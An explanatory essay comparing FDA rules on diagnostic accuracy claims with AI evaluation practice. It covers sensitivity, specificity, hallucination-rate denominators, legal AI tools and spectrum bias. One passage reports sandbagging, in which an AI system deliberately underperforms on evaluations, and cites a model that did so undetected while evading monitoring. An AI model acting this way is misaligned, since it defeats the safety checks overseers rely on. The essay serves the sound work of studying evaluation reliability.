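# What AI safety evaluations could borrow from the regulation of diagnostic test accuracy claims

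## What an accuracy claim means for a diagnostic test and for an AI system

A diagnostic test checks whether a person has a particular condition, such as an infection, a tumour or a recent heart attack. Its accuracy is the extent to which its results match who actually has the condition. Manufacturers measure accuracy in studies, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these studies when a manufacturer applies to sell a test. Over several decades, statisticians, medical journals and regulators have worked out how to choose patients for these studies, how to establish whether each patient has the condition, and which words a manufacturer may use to describe the result.

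Developers of artificial intelligence publish accuracy claims too. They report how often a language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, which produces text in reply to text) answers correctly, how often it makes things up, and whether it has abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Companies and governments use these figures to decide whether to release or adopt a system, but few rules govern them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". What AI evaluation can borrow from the regulation of diagnostic tests depends on how much the two kinds of accuracy claim have in common, which is easiest to see from the arithmetic of a single diagnostic study.

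### The two-by-two table

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) contains a worked example that covers most of that arithmetic. The guidance is not legally binding, and it covers tests with two possible results, positive and negative. In the example, a laboratory takes one specimen from each of 220 people in the test's intended use population, the people for whom the manufacturer offers the test. The laboratory runs the new test on every specimen and also applies the reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. A reference standard can be a single procedure or a combination, including follow-up of the patient over time, but it must not take the new test's result into account. According to the reference standard, 51 people have the condition and 169 do not.

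| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 44 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) | 45 |
| Test negative | 7 (false negatives) | 168 (true negatives) | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, which here is 44 / (44 + 7) = 44/51, or 86.3%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, which is 168 / (168 + 1) = 168/169, or 99.4%. Each figure uses only one column of the table. The positive predictive value uses the top row instead. It is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is 44/45, or 97.8%. With the same test, it would be lower if the condition were rarer.

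The FDA recommends that manufacturers report sensitivity and specificity together, as both fractions and percentages. The fraction shows how many patients the figure is based on, since 86.3% could come from 51 patients or 5,100.

### What the confidence interval covers

Testing another 220 people from the same population would have produced slightly different percentages, and a confidence interval measures how different. In the FDA's example, the 95% intervals, calculated with the score method, are 74.3% to 93.2% for sensitivity and 96.7% to 99.9% for specificity.

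The reasoning behind those limits can be followed by hand. If the test's true sensitivity were 74.3%, it would catch 37.9 of 51 people on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1, and the observed 44 would lie 1.96 standard deviations above that average. If the true sensitivity were 93.2%, the average would be 47.5 and the standard deviation 1.8, and 44 would lie 1.96 standard deviations below. Chance alone produces a gap larger than this only about one time in twenty. The interval therefore collects every true sensitivity with which a result of 44 out of 51 is reasonably compatible. With p for the observed share, n for the number of people and z = 1.96, the limits are

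(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Under the usual interpretation of a 95% confidence interval, if researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*).

The interval for sensitivity is 19 percentage points wide and the interval for specificity only 3. This is partly because sensitivity was estimated from 51 people and specificity from 169, and also because proportions close to 100% vary less from sample to sample. A study of 220 people can therefore be rather small for measuring how many cases a test misses. On these data, a manufacturer could not safely claim that the test catches at least 80% of cases, even though it caught 86.3% of those in the study.

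The same formula applies to a language model that answers 44 of 51 questions correctly, provided that the questions are a fair sample of the kind its users will ask. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so evaluators run several trials per question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, recommends reporting results with standard errors or intervals. In AI 800-3, NIST developed a method for stating the uncertainty of such scores and tried it on 22 models and three sets of test questions.

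All of this concerns only random sampling error. If a study leaves out early cases that are hard to detect, or if the reference standard is often wrong, the estimate will be systematically too high or too low. Adding subjects narrows the confidence interval, but the FDA warns that it does not reduce this bias.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

In everyday use, "accuracy" means the share of all results that are correct. In the example it is (44 + 168) / 220, or 96.4%. That figure depends heavily on how many of the people tested have the condition.

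In a population of 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill, the same test correctly flags about 86 of the 100 ill people and correctly clears about 9,841 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so it is right 99.3% of the time. A test that never flags anyone is right about all 9,900 healthy people, so its accuracy is 99%. The two tests differ by about 0.3 percentage points in overall accuracy, even though the first finds most of the ill people and the second finds none.

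Sensitivity and specificity make it easy to spot a test that never flags anyone, because its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%. The FDA points out that a test has no diagnostic value when its sensitivity equals one minus its specificity, because it then flags the same share of ill people as of healthy people. For a test that never flags anyone, both shares are 0%. McKinney and colleagues describe the same problem for language models that read medical notes. If 5% of notes document a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

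The problem can also appear when the condition is less rare. In another of the FDA's examples, two tests each match an older comparison method for 552 of 572 people, or 96.5%. One test detects 40 of the 59 people who were positive by the older method (67.8%), while the other detects 40 of 41 (97.6%). These figures are percent agreement, which is how often a test matches a comparison method that is not good enough to serve as a reference standard. The FDA discourages manufacturers from using the overall figure on its own.

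### The terms of AI evaluation

Many accuracy figures for language models come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure, which lets developers compare models. When the answers are free text, developers often use another language model, called an AI grader, to judge whether the output is correct or acceptable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to check AI graders against human judgement on a representative sample.

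When developers release a model, they report its test results and safeguards in a system card. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the evaluations the company ran before deployment.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact. Definitions differ, so each hallucination figure needs to come with its own definition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, include misleading information as well as inaccurate information. McKinney and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the frequency of statements that a source text does not support. The literature review in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates conflicts with known facts from departures from the supplied text or instructions. For example, a summary can be entirely true and still include information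 that is not in the source document.

Accuracy alone can mislead when an AI system can abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Suppose two systems each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses at the remaining 40 and gets 10 right, while the other abstains on all 40. The guessing system scores higher on accuracy, 70% to 60%, but it gives users 30 false answers and the abstaining system gives none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this way of grading helps to explain why hallucinations persist, because developers optimise their models to do well on tests and most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. If they are right, grading by accuracy alone helps to cause errors as well as hiding them.

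### The AI system as test and the AI system as patient

There are two ways to lay the diagnostic vocabulary over AI, and they suit different claims.

In the more obvious analogy, the AI system is the test. A question or document takes the place of the patient, and the system's answer takes the place of the test result. Some tasks of this kind fit the two-by-two table exactly. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) studied real conversations between users and Ash, a mental health chatbot. A language model checked sessions for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and a session counted as positive if the model flagged it in at least three of four runs. Clinicians, working blind, labelled a random sample of 600 conversations. The study could then calculate sensitivity, specificity and predictive values against those labels, with exact 95% confidence intervals, much as for a blood test.

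Open-ended questions fit less well. "Who designed this bridge?" has no condition that is present or absent. The answer can be right, wrong or an abstention, and sensitivity and specificity have no obvious counterparts, so developers report an error rate instead, typically a hallucination rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines this as the share of responses that contain any factual error. The company measured it on conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI states that these cases are especially error-prone and do not represent its ordinary traffic. A medical equivalent would be a study that recruited only patients whom earlier tests had misdiagnosed. Such a study could be very useful, but nobody should read its error rate as the rate for the general population.

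In the other arrangement, the AI system is the patient, the safety evaluation is the test, and the dangerous ability or behaviour it is meant to detect is the condition. The typical claim is "this model cannot do X". For example, OpenAI reports in the same system card that in cybersecurity testing two of the three GPT-5.6 models could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets on their own, and that none of the three reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

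In medical terms these are negative test results, and how reassuring a negative result is depends on sensitivity, which here means how often the evaluation would find the ability in models that have it. Sensitivity can be calculated in the FDA's example because a reference standard identified the seven people whom the test had missed. To calculate it for a safety evaluation, evaluators would need a set of models they already knew had the ability, and would then count how many the evaluation detected. A system card for one family of models cannot provide that count.

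Accepting a positive result requires less trust, since a model that completes an attack under test conditions has shown that it can. Two months after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported a positive result, announcing that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Negative results are weaker evidence. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that an assessment uncovers is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Some developers have not claimed a negative result at all, and have warned that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models.

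Comparing an AI system to a patient also has limits. Safety evaluators work largely with proxies, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains. They do not stage a biological attack to find out whether a model would help, so they measure things like its knowledge of laboratory protocols or the planning time it saves a volunteer. Diagnostic tests often rely on markers too, but their makers can usually compare the marker with the disease. A patient's blood also does not change because someone is about to test it, whereas an AI system can perform below its real capabilities on an evaluation, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in tests where the company pushed it to evade monitoring.

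| | Diagnostic test | AI system as test | AI system as patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | A swab, scan or blood test | The AI system | The safety evaluation |
| The case | A person | A question, document or conversation | The AI system |
| Typical claim | "Sensitivity 86.3% (44/51)" | A hallucination rate | "This model cannot do X" |
| The error to fear | A missed illness | A false answer presented as fact | A dangerous ability that the evaluation missed |

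The two arrangements often occur together. When an AI grader scores the transcripts of a safety evaluation, the grader is a test with its own errors, and it is part of a larger test in which another model takes the place of the patient.

A mistake at any of six points can distort the accuracy figure that a buyer or regulator reads. A developer or manufacturer first makes a claim about a particular use and kind of error. Someone then selects the cases, and someone decides the correct answer for each. The number of cases and how common the condition is limit what anyone can conclude from the result. The investigators then write a report, which may or may not let readers check what they did. Finally, an outside body may review the evidence.

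## What exactly is claimed: the use, the error and the denominator

A sensitivity of 86.3% is useful only to a doctor who knows what the test detects and which patients the manufacturer tested it on. The FDA calls what a test detects the target condition, which can be a disease, a stage of a disease, or any state of health that should prompt someone to start, change or stop a treatment. The manufacturer should define it precisely enough that two investigators would sort the same patients into the same groups, for example as "a heart attack by the World Health Organization's criteria" rather than "heart trouble".

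An accuracy claim also applies to a particular group of people. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the intended use population and, separately, the people who took part in the study, because the same test can perform differently in different groups. Suppose a company offers hospitals a blood test for heart attacks, for patients who arrive with chest pain. In its study, the test is negative for 80 of 100 such patients who are not having a heart attack, and for 399 of 400 healthy volunteers. If the company pools the two groups, it can report that the test is negative for 479 of 500 people without a heart attack, or 95.8%. An emergency doctor who believed this figure would expect about four false alarms in every 100 chest-pain patients without a heart attack, but the study found 20.

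The FDA recommends that manufacturers report the two groups separately, and that they do not use the word "specificity" for the volunteers at all. The term applies only to people in the intended use population who do not have the condition, since those are the people whom the doctor needs help in telling apart from the sick. (Spectrum bias is a related error, which arises when a study leaves out part of the range of patients within the intended population.)

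An AI accuracy claim needs the same parts: a use, a kind of error and a set of cases. Hallucination rates illustrate what happens when these vary.

### What a hallucination rate counts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), now mainly of historical interest, reported two measures of factual error for the same models. OpenAI ran the models, with web browsing, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader checked for factual errors. The first measure is the share of factual claims that contain a minor or major error, and the second is the share of responses that contain at least one major error. A chart from OpenAI gives the figures.

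| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI could truthfully announce that gpt-5-thinking hallucinated 65% less than its predecessor o3, or 78% less, depending on the column. GPT-4o is slightly worse than o3 by the first measure and slightly better by the second. These gaps are small, but the last column suggests one reason for the reversal. The figures imply that o3 made about 8.8 claims per response and GPT-4o about 7.8, so o3 had more chances for error in each response.

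The definition of an error matters even more than the length. About 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, and it made roughly 7.5 claims per response, which works out to about one wrong claim in every three responses. If those errors were independent, around 29% of its responses would contain an error of some kind, six times the 4.8% that contained a major one. The real share would be lower if the errors clustered in a few responses. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 counts any factual error and uses flagged conversations, so plotting the two cards' rates together would not show a trend.

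A third kind of measure applies to short questions with a single right answer, where the model may also abstain. In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions on the SimpleQA benchmark correctly and 26% wrongly, so it abstained on the remaining 52%. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 26%, using all questions as the denominator. The rate would have been 33% if OpenAI had divided by the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and 54% if it had divided by the questions the model attempted.

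Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, chose the second of these denominators for a benchmark that is now widely used. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and the authors made them hard enough that only an expert in the field should know the answer. The model has no search tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. If *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions, then

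hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The formula excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. This is quite different from how often its answers are wrong, as two hypothetical models show.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong | 24% | 21% |
| Abstains | 16% | 49% |
| Wrong, among questions not answered correctly | 24/40 = 60% | 21/70 = 30% |
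| Wrong, among questions attempted | 24/84 = 29% | 21/51 = 41% |

Model A hallucinates twice as often as model B by the AA-Omniscience definition. But a user has more reason to doubt an answer from model B, because 41% of B's answers are false, against 29% of A's. The last row is rather like a predictive value, because it starts from the result the user sees and depends on how many of the questions the model can answer. The row above it is closer to specificity, since it covers only cases where the model had no right answer to give and measures how often it declined to answer.

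Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Model A scores 36 and model B scores 9. A heavier penalty for each wrong answer narrows the gap, but B overtakes A only if a wrong answer does more than ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Real models show the same reversal. When the benchmark was launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while Grok 4 had 39% and 64%. These figures imply that Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and Grok on about 39%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about 50% of Grok's. Jackson and colleagues described Haiku as more reliable than other models of similar accuracy, and suggested it for systems that can pass a question on to a search tool.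 That recommendation is sensible for such systems, but it would be a poor one for a person who reads the answers without checking them.

At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best index was 4.8. Scores have since risen a great deal, even though the company removed questions that had become too easy. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the late 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

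Fable's index and accuracy imply that it was wrong on about 12% of questions, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. About 13% of the answers it gave were false, but a reader who saw only the 57% might conclude that most of what the model states is false. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model can get a low rate without knowing much, and one that abstained on every question would score 0%.

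### Abstentions and equivocal results

A diagnostic test can also fail to give a clear result, for example when a line on a test strip is too faint to read or a measurement falls in a zone the manufacturer has marked as unclear. The FDA calls such results equivocal and advises manufacturers not to discard them, because estimates of the test's performance based only on the remaining results will probably be biased.

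Suppose a study includes 60 people with a condition, and the test is positive in 44, negative in 7 and equivocal in 9. Without the equivocal results, sensitivity is 44/51, the same 86.3% as in the FDA's example of 220 people. One option the FDA mentions is to report performance twice. Sensitivity is 53/60, or 88.3%, if the equivocal results count as positive, and 44/60, or 73.3%, if they count as negative. Specificity moves the other way, because equivocal results in people without the condition become false positives in the first calculation and true negatives in the second. The FDA adds that this may not suit every test, and asks for the number of equivocal results, broken down by whether the reference standard found the condition.

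Reporting the failure rate twice would work for language models. If abstentions count as acceptable, model A fails on 24% of questions and model B on 21%. If they count as failures, A fails on 40% and B on 70%. Because B's range is so wide, a buyer's choice between the two depends almost entirely on how much an abstention matters. A hospital pharmacist who can look up the answer elsewhere may not mind one, but a customer service line that abstains on half of all calls is of little use. It would be even simpler to publish the four counts (right, partly right, wrong and abstained), from which any reader can calculate every rate.

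The comparison has a limit, though. A patient either has the condition or does not, so an equivocal result always means the test failed to settle the matter. But declining is a language model's best response to some questions, because they have no answer or assume something false. Evaluators need to mark those questions in advance, or they will penalise a model for correctly declining.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

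In 2023 and 2024, publishers of legal databases began to sell AI research tools to lawyers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its tool did not make up facts. The companies cited retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents in a database and a language model then writes an answer based on them.

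*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before the evaluation, so that they could not later select the questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand.

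The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Their definition of hallucination is a clear target condition, and wider than the one LexisNexis had in mind. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the tool offered a real case that a different judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense. By that standard, as the researchers point out, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still count as "hallucination-free".

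Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, on just over one question in six, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reported that, among complete answers, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's higher rate was partly due to length, since its answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave Westlaw more opportunities for at least one error.

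The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on articles by the company's own lawyers instead of on court decisions. In a statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company replied that research into primary law "is not its intended use" and that Westlaw's tool was the right one. The researchers answered that they had asked for access to that tool several times and been refused. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

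The company's second reply was about the questions. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, wrote that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. Its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements, had found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Magesh and colleagues partly agree. They did not intend their rate as an estimate for everyday legal queries, whose distribution only the vendors know. They chose challenging questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising suggested.

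So 42% and 90% could both be right, for different populations of questions. In diagnostics, a complaint that investigators had tested the wrong population would be serious. But a manufacturer is expected to state the intended use itself and to show the data. Thomson Reuters had marketed the Practical Law database as covering all major practice areas, and it did not publish the questions behind the 90%. A law firm could not tell which figure applied to its own work.

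LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. LexisNexis (2024) then explained that it promised "not perfection" but only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, the company later removed even that wording from the title of a blog post, which now promises "trustworthy" citations. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed the term "errors" instead, because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. This would help buyers, since a misdescribed case is harder to check than a fabricated one, which they can easily look up. Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a medical AI company, requires the company to explain what any hallucination rate it advertises means.

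The narrow definition still causes problems. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. Every authority in the brief was real, but the brief contained false quotations and misleading arguments, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The court held that citing real cases did not excuse the lawyer.

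The Stanford figures describe products from spring 2024, so they can't be quoted as current. The nearest successor is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 questions from law firms to three legal AI products and ChatGPT, and had lawyers and law librarians grade the answers blind. Vals AI dropped one question because it contained a mistake. On questions they were able to respond to, the legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four did better than a group of practising lawyers working without generative AI. Vals AI listed the non-answers separately, and Midpage had the most, with 11.

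These results are encouraging, but they do not settle the earlier dispute. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were all missing. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their results, the published scores will tend to come from those that did well. A more recent benchmark, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, penalizes errors more strictly. It has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and work containing a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

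### Models with no single intended use

Legal research is at least a recognisable activity, but developers of general-purpose models could object that the idea of an intended use does not apply to them. A blood test looks for one condition, whereas people use ChatGPT to plan holidays, check contracts and ask about rashes, and its developer cannot list everything they will try. Magesh and colleagues met this problem even within law, because users can type an unlimited range of legal questions into a chat window.

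The usual reply is that a claim needs an intended use even if the model does not have one. Vals AI measured ChatGPT's accuracy at legal research without OpenAI having to declare it a legal research tool. The result is a claim about certain types of US legal questions and does not cover medical questions, for example. Developers and outside testers can make as many such claims as they have evidence for, and they have good reason to keep them separate because the best model can differ by field. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Jackson and colleagues concluded that users should choose a model by its performance in their own field rather than by its overall score.

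This reply works well for organisations that adopt a model for a particular job. A hospital that wants summaries of discharge letters can define the task, the readers and the errors that matter, and then test the model on its own letters. The reply works less well for the public. Developers will never measure more than a small share of the uses that people find, and an average over all uses can hide large differences between them. If a model errs on 1% of everyday questions and 41% of medical ones, and a tenth of all questions are medical, its overall error rate is 5%. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 are averages of this type. Their population is defined as ChatGPT conversations, but no individual user has a representative sample of those.

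Users also cannot tell which uses a claim covers. The Thomson Reuters tools accepted questions that the company says it had not designed them to answer, and Dahn conceded that such products could be more explicit about their limits. A claim about specific uses therefore protects people only if the product warns them when a question falls outside the tested uses, or does not answer it.

For dangerous abilities, restricting a claim to intended uses would defeat its purpose, because helping someone build a weapon is not an intended use. The developer must instead define the target condition precisely. For GPT-5, OpenAI defined its "High" threshold in biology as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. This specifies who receives the help and how serious the harm is. OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level even though it had no definitive evidence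 that the model had reached it. An evaluation that measured how much the model helped trained virologists would be testing for a different condition, and a negative result for novices would not apply to virologists.

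## Which cases are tested: spectrum bias and representative samples

A manufacturer that has defined a condition and an intended use still has to find people to test. Patients with advanced, confirmed illness are easy to find in hospital records, and healthy volunteers are easy to recruit. People with early or unclear symptoms are harder to find and to diagnose with certainty, so studies often lack them, even though they are the people doctors most need a test for. The result is spectrum bias, which makes the test look more accurate than it will be in use.

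Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients with symptoms of a bowel disease, and 200 of them have it. The invented figures below show how many patients in each group get the right result from a blood test.

| Group | Patients | Right results |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| Moderate disease | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| Early disease | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Another illness with similar symptoms | 600 | 510 (85%) |
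| No illness | 200 | 198 (99%) |

Across the whole clinic, sensitivity is 136/200, or 68%, and specificity is 708/800, or 88.5%. A study that compared only the severe cases with the people who had no illness would report 95% and 99%. The test does better on these two groups because advanced disease usually releases more of whatever the test measures, and healthy people have no other illness that might trigger a positive result. The study's counts would be correct, but it would leave out 760 of the 1,000 patients, who account for 152 of the test's 156 mistakes.

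Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978. They argued that a test may look better than it is at both ruling a disease in and ruling it out unless researchers study a broad spectrum of patients with and without the disease. Their examples included the test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release into the blood, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which doctors hoped would identify bacterial infections. Both tests met with early optimism and then disillusionment, which Ransohoff and Feinstein thought better studies might have prevented.

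### How large the effect is

Lijmer and colleagues measured the effect in 1999, using 184 published studies of diagnostic tests. Some were case-control studies, in which researchers recruit one group known to have the disease and a separate group known to be free of it. Others took patients as they arrived with symptoms and found out afterwards who was ill. To compare the designs, Lijmer and colleagues used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines all four cells of the two-by-two table:

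diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives).

They then divided the ratio from studies with a given flaw by the ratio from studies without it. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, a result above 1 means the flawed studies overestimate accuracy. For case-control studies, the result was 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

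A threefold difference in odds looks smaller when converted to percentages. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. If a case-control study tripled that to 48, the test would appear to have sensitivity and specificity of about 87%. The limits of the confidence interval correspond to 85% and 89%.

Rutjes and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2006 with 487 studies, and looked separately at those that compared severe cases with healthy people. These overestimated the odds ratio by a factor of 4.9, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data were compatible with anything from a modest underestimate to a very large overestimate. The result for studies that did not enrol patients consecutively was more precise, at 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1). Both analyses could miss some bias, because a study flaw can raise sensitivity and lower specificity, or the reverse,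 and the two effects may then cancel out in the odds ratio.

The effect also varies between tests. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review of a genetic test, found much the same accuracy after excluding four studies that had recruited control patients nobody suspected of having the disease. But only five studies remained, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the review could have missed a fairly large effect. Some fields have few better studies. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* drew on 57 case-control studies and only 18 that tested a cross-section of patients.

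Case-control sampling does not always cause bias. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) started with 1,295 consecutive patients whom doctors suspected of having a blood clot in a deep vein. The study repeatedly drew smaller samples from this group, with between one and four clot-free patients for every patient with a clot. The accuracy estimates were very similar to those from the full group. All the clot-free patients in these samples had symptoms that made a doctor suspect a clot, so the samples kept the difficult cases. Researchers can therefore change the proportion of ill people in a sample and correct for it in the calculation, but they cannot correct for leaving out a type of patient entirely.

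### What the FDA asks of a sample

The FDA recommends that manufacturers include subjects across the entire range of disease states, subjects with other medical conditions that could cause a wrong result, and subjects from different demographic groups. If the condition is rare, a manufacturer may need to add positive cases, but the agency warns that it may not be appropriate to pool their results with those of the other positive cases. Manufacturers may also use stored specimens. A claim of sensitivity or specificity can be appropriate if the specimens represent the population the test is intended for, including unclear cases, and the manufacturer should describe what its selection left out.

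A representative set of patients is not enough if the study conditions are artificial, so the FDA also recommends testing the final version of the device, according to its final instructions, with several users of differing expertise. AI developers often test under conditions that differ from those of actual use, sometimes for good reasons. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for disallowed content without the additional safeguards in its products, because it wanted the model itself to meet its safety standard. The scores therefore apply only to the model, and customers who use the complete product may see fewer failures.

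*Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022) gives more specific advice for AI systems that read medical images, with 15 principles developed with the UK National Screening Committee's AI group. It recommends using images from several centres, collected from consecutive or randomly chosen patients. Where a disease is too rare for this, it suggests including every consecutive patient who has it and a random sample of those who do not, much as Biesheuvel and colleagues did.

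### Workado's text detector

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a complaint in April 2025. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing accurately, but Workado's users submitted marketing content. The model's accuracy on non-academic text was about 53%.

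Workado also told customers that the detector had learned from many kinds of writing, among them blogs and Wikipedia, and would therefore work better for ordinary users. The FTC alleged that this was untrue as well. If so, a customer who wondered whether the 98% applied to blog posts would have found the wrong answer on the company's website.

This is an extreme case of spectrum bias, since the detector could not handle the kind of text that most users submitted. If it was right 98% of the time on academic writing and 53% of the time on everything else, and a tenth of the texts users submitted were academic, its overall accuracy would be 57.5%.

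The FTC described the 53% figure in two ways. When it announced the case, it called 53% the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and the director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection said the detector "did no better than a coin toss". In the notice, 53% is the accuracy on AI-generated text, which would make it a sensitivity. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human writing would miss almost half of the AI text, but every flag would be correct. A detector with that sensitivity would be as useless as a coin toss only if it also flagged about 53% of human writing. The FTC gave neither the share of human writing flagged nor the number of texts tested, so its accuracy figure is incomplete by the FDA's reporting standards.

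Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none after considering two public comments. The order runs for 20 years, with some exceptions, and covers any product that Workado claims can detect AI-generated text, images or video. Workado may make claims about how well such a product works only if they are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them, as the FTC generally requires. According to the FTC's summary of the proposed terms, the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado must keep the evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. The company also had to email eligible customers about the settlement, and must report on its compliance after one year and annually for the next three years.

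The provisions do not include a fine, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088. They also do not specify how many texts, or which kinds, Workado would have to test before advertising a new figure. The FTC has not told companies what sample they should use, although it can punish them for using the wrong one.

### Samples of hard cases

Workado's figure was too flattering, but AI developers also publish figures that understate how well their models perform. Leading models now answer ordinary questions so well that an ordinary sample may contain too few failures to show whether a new model has improved. Developers therefore collect cases that earlier models got wrong.

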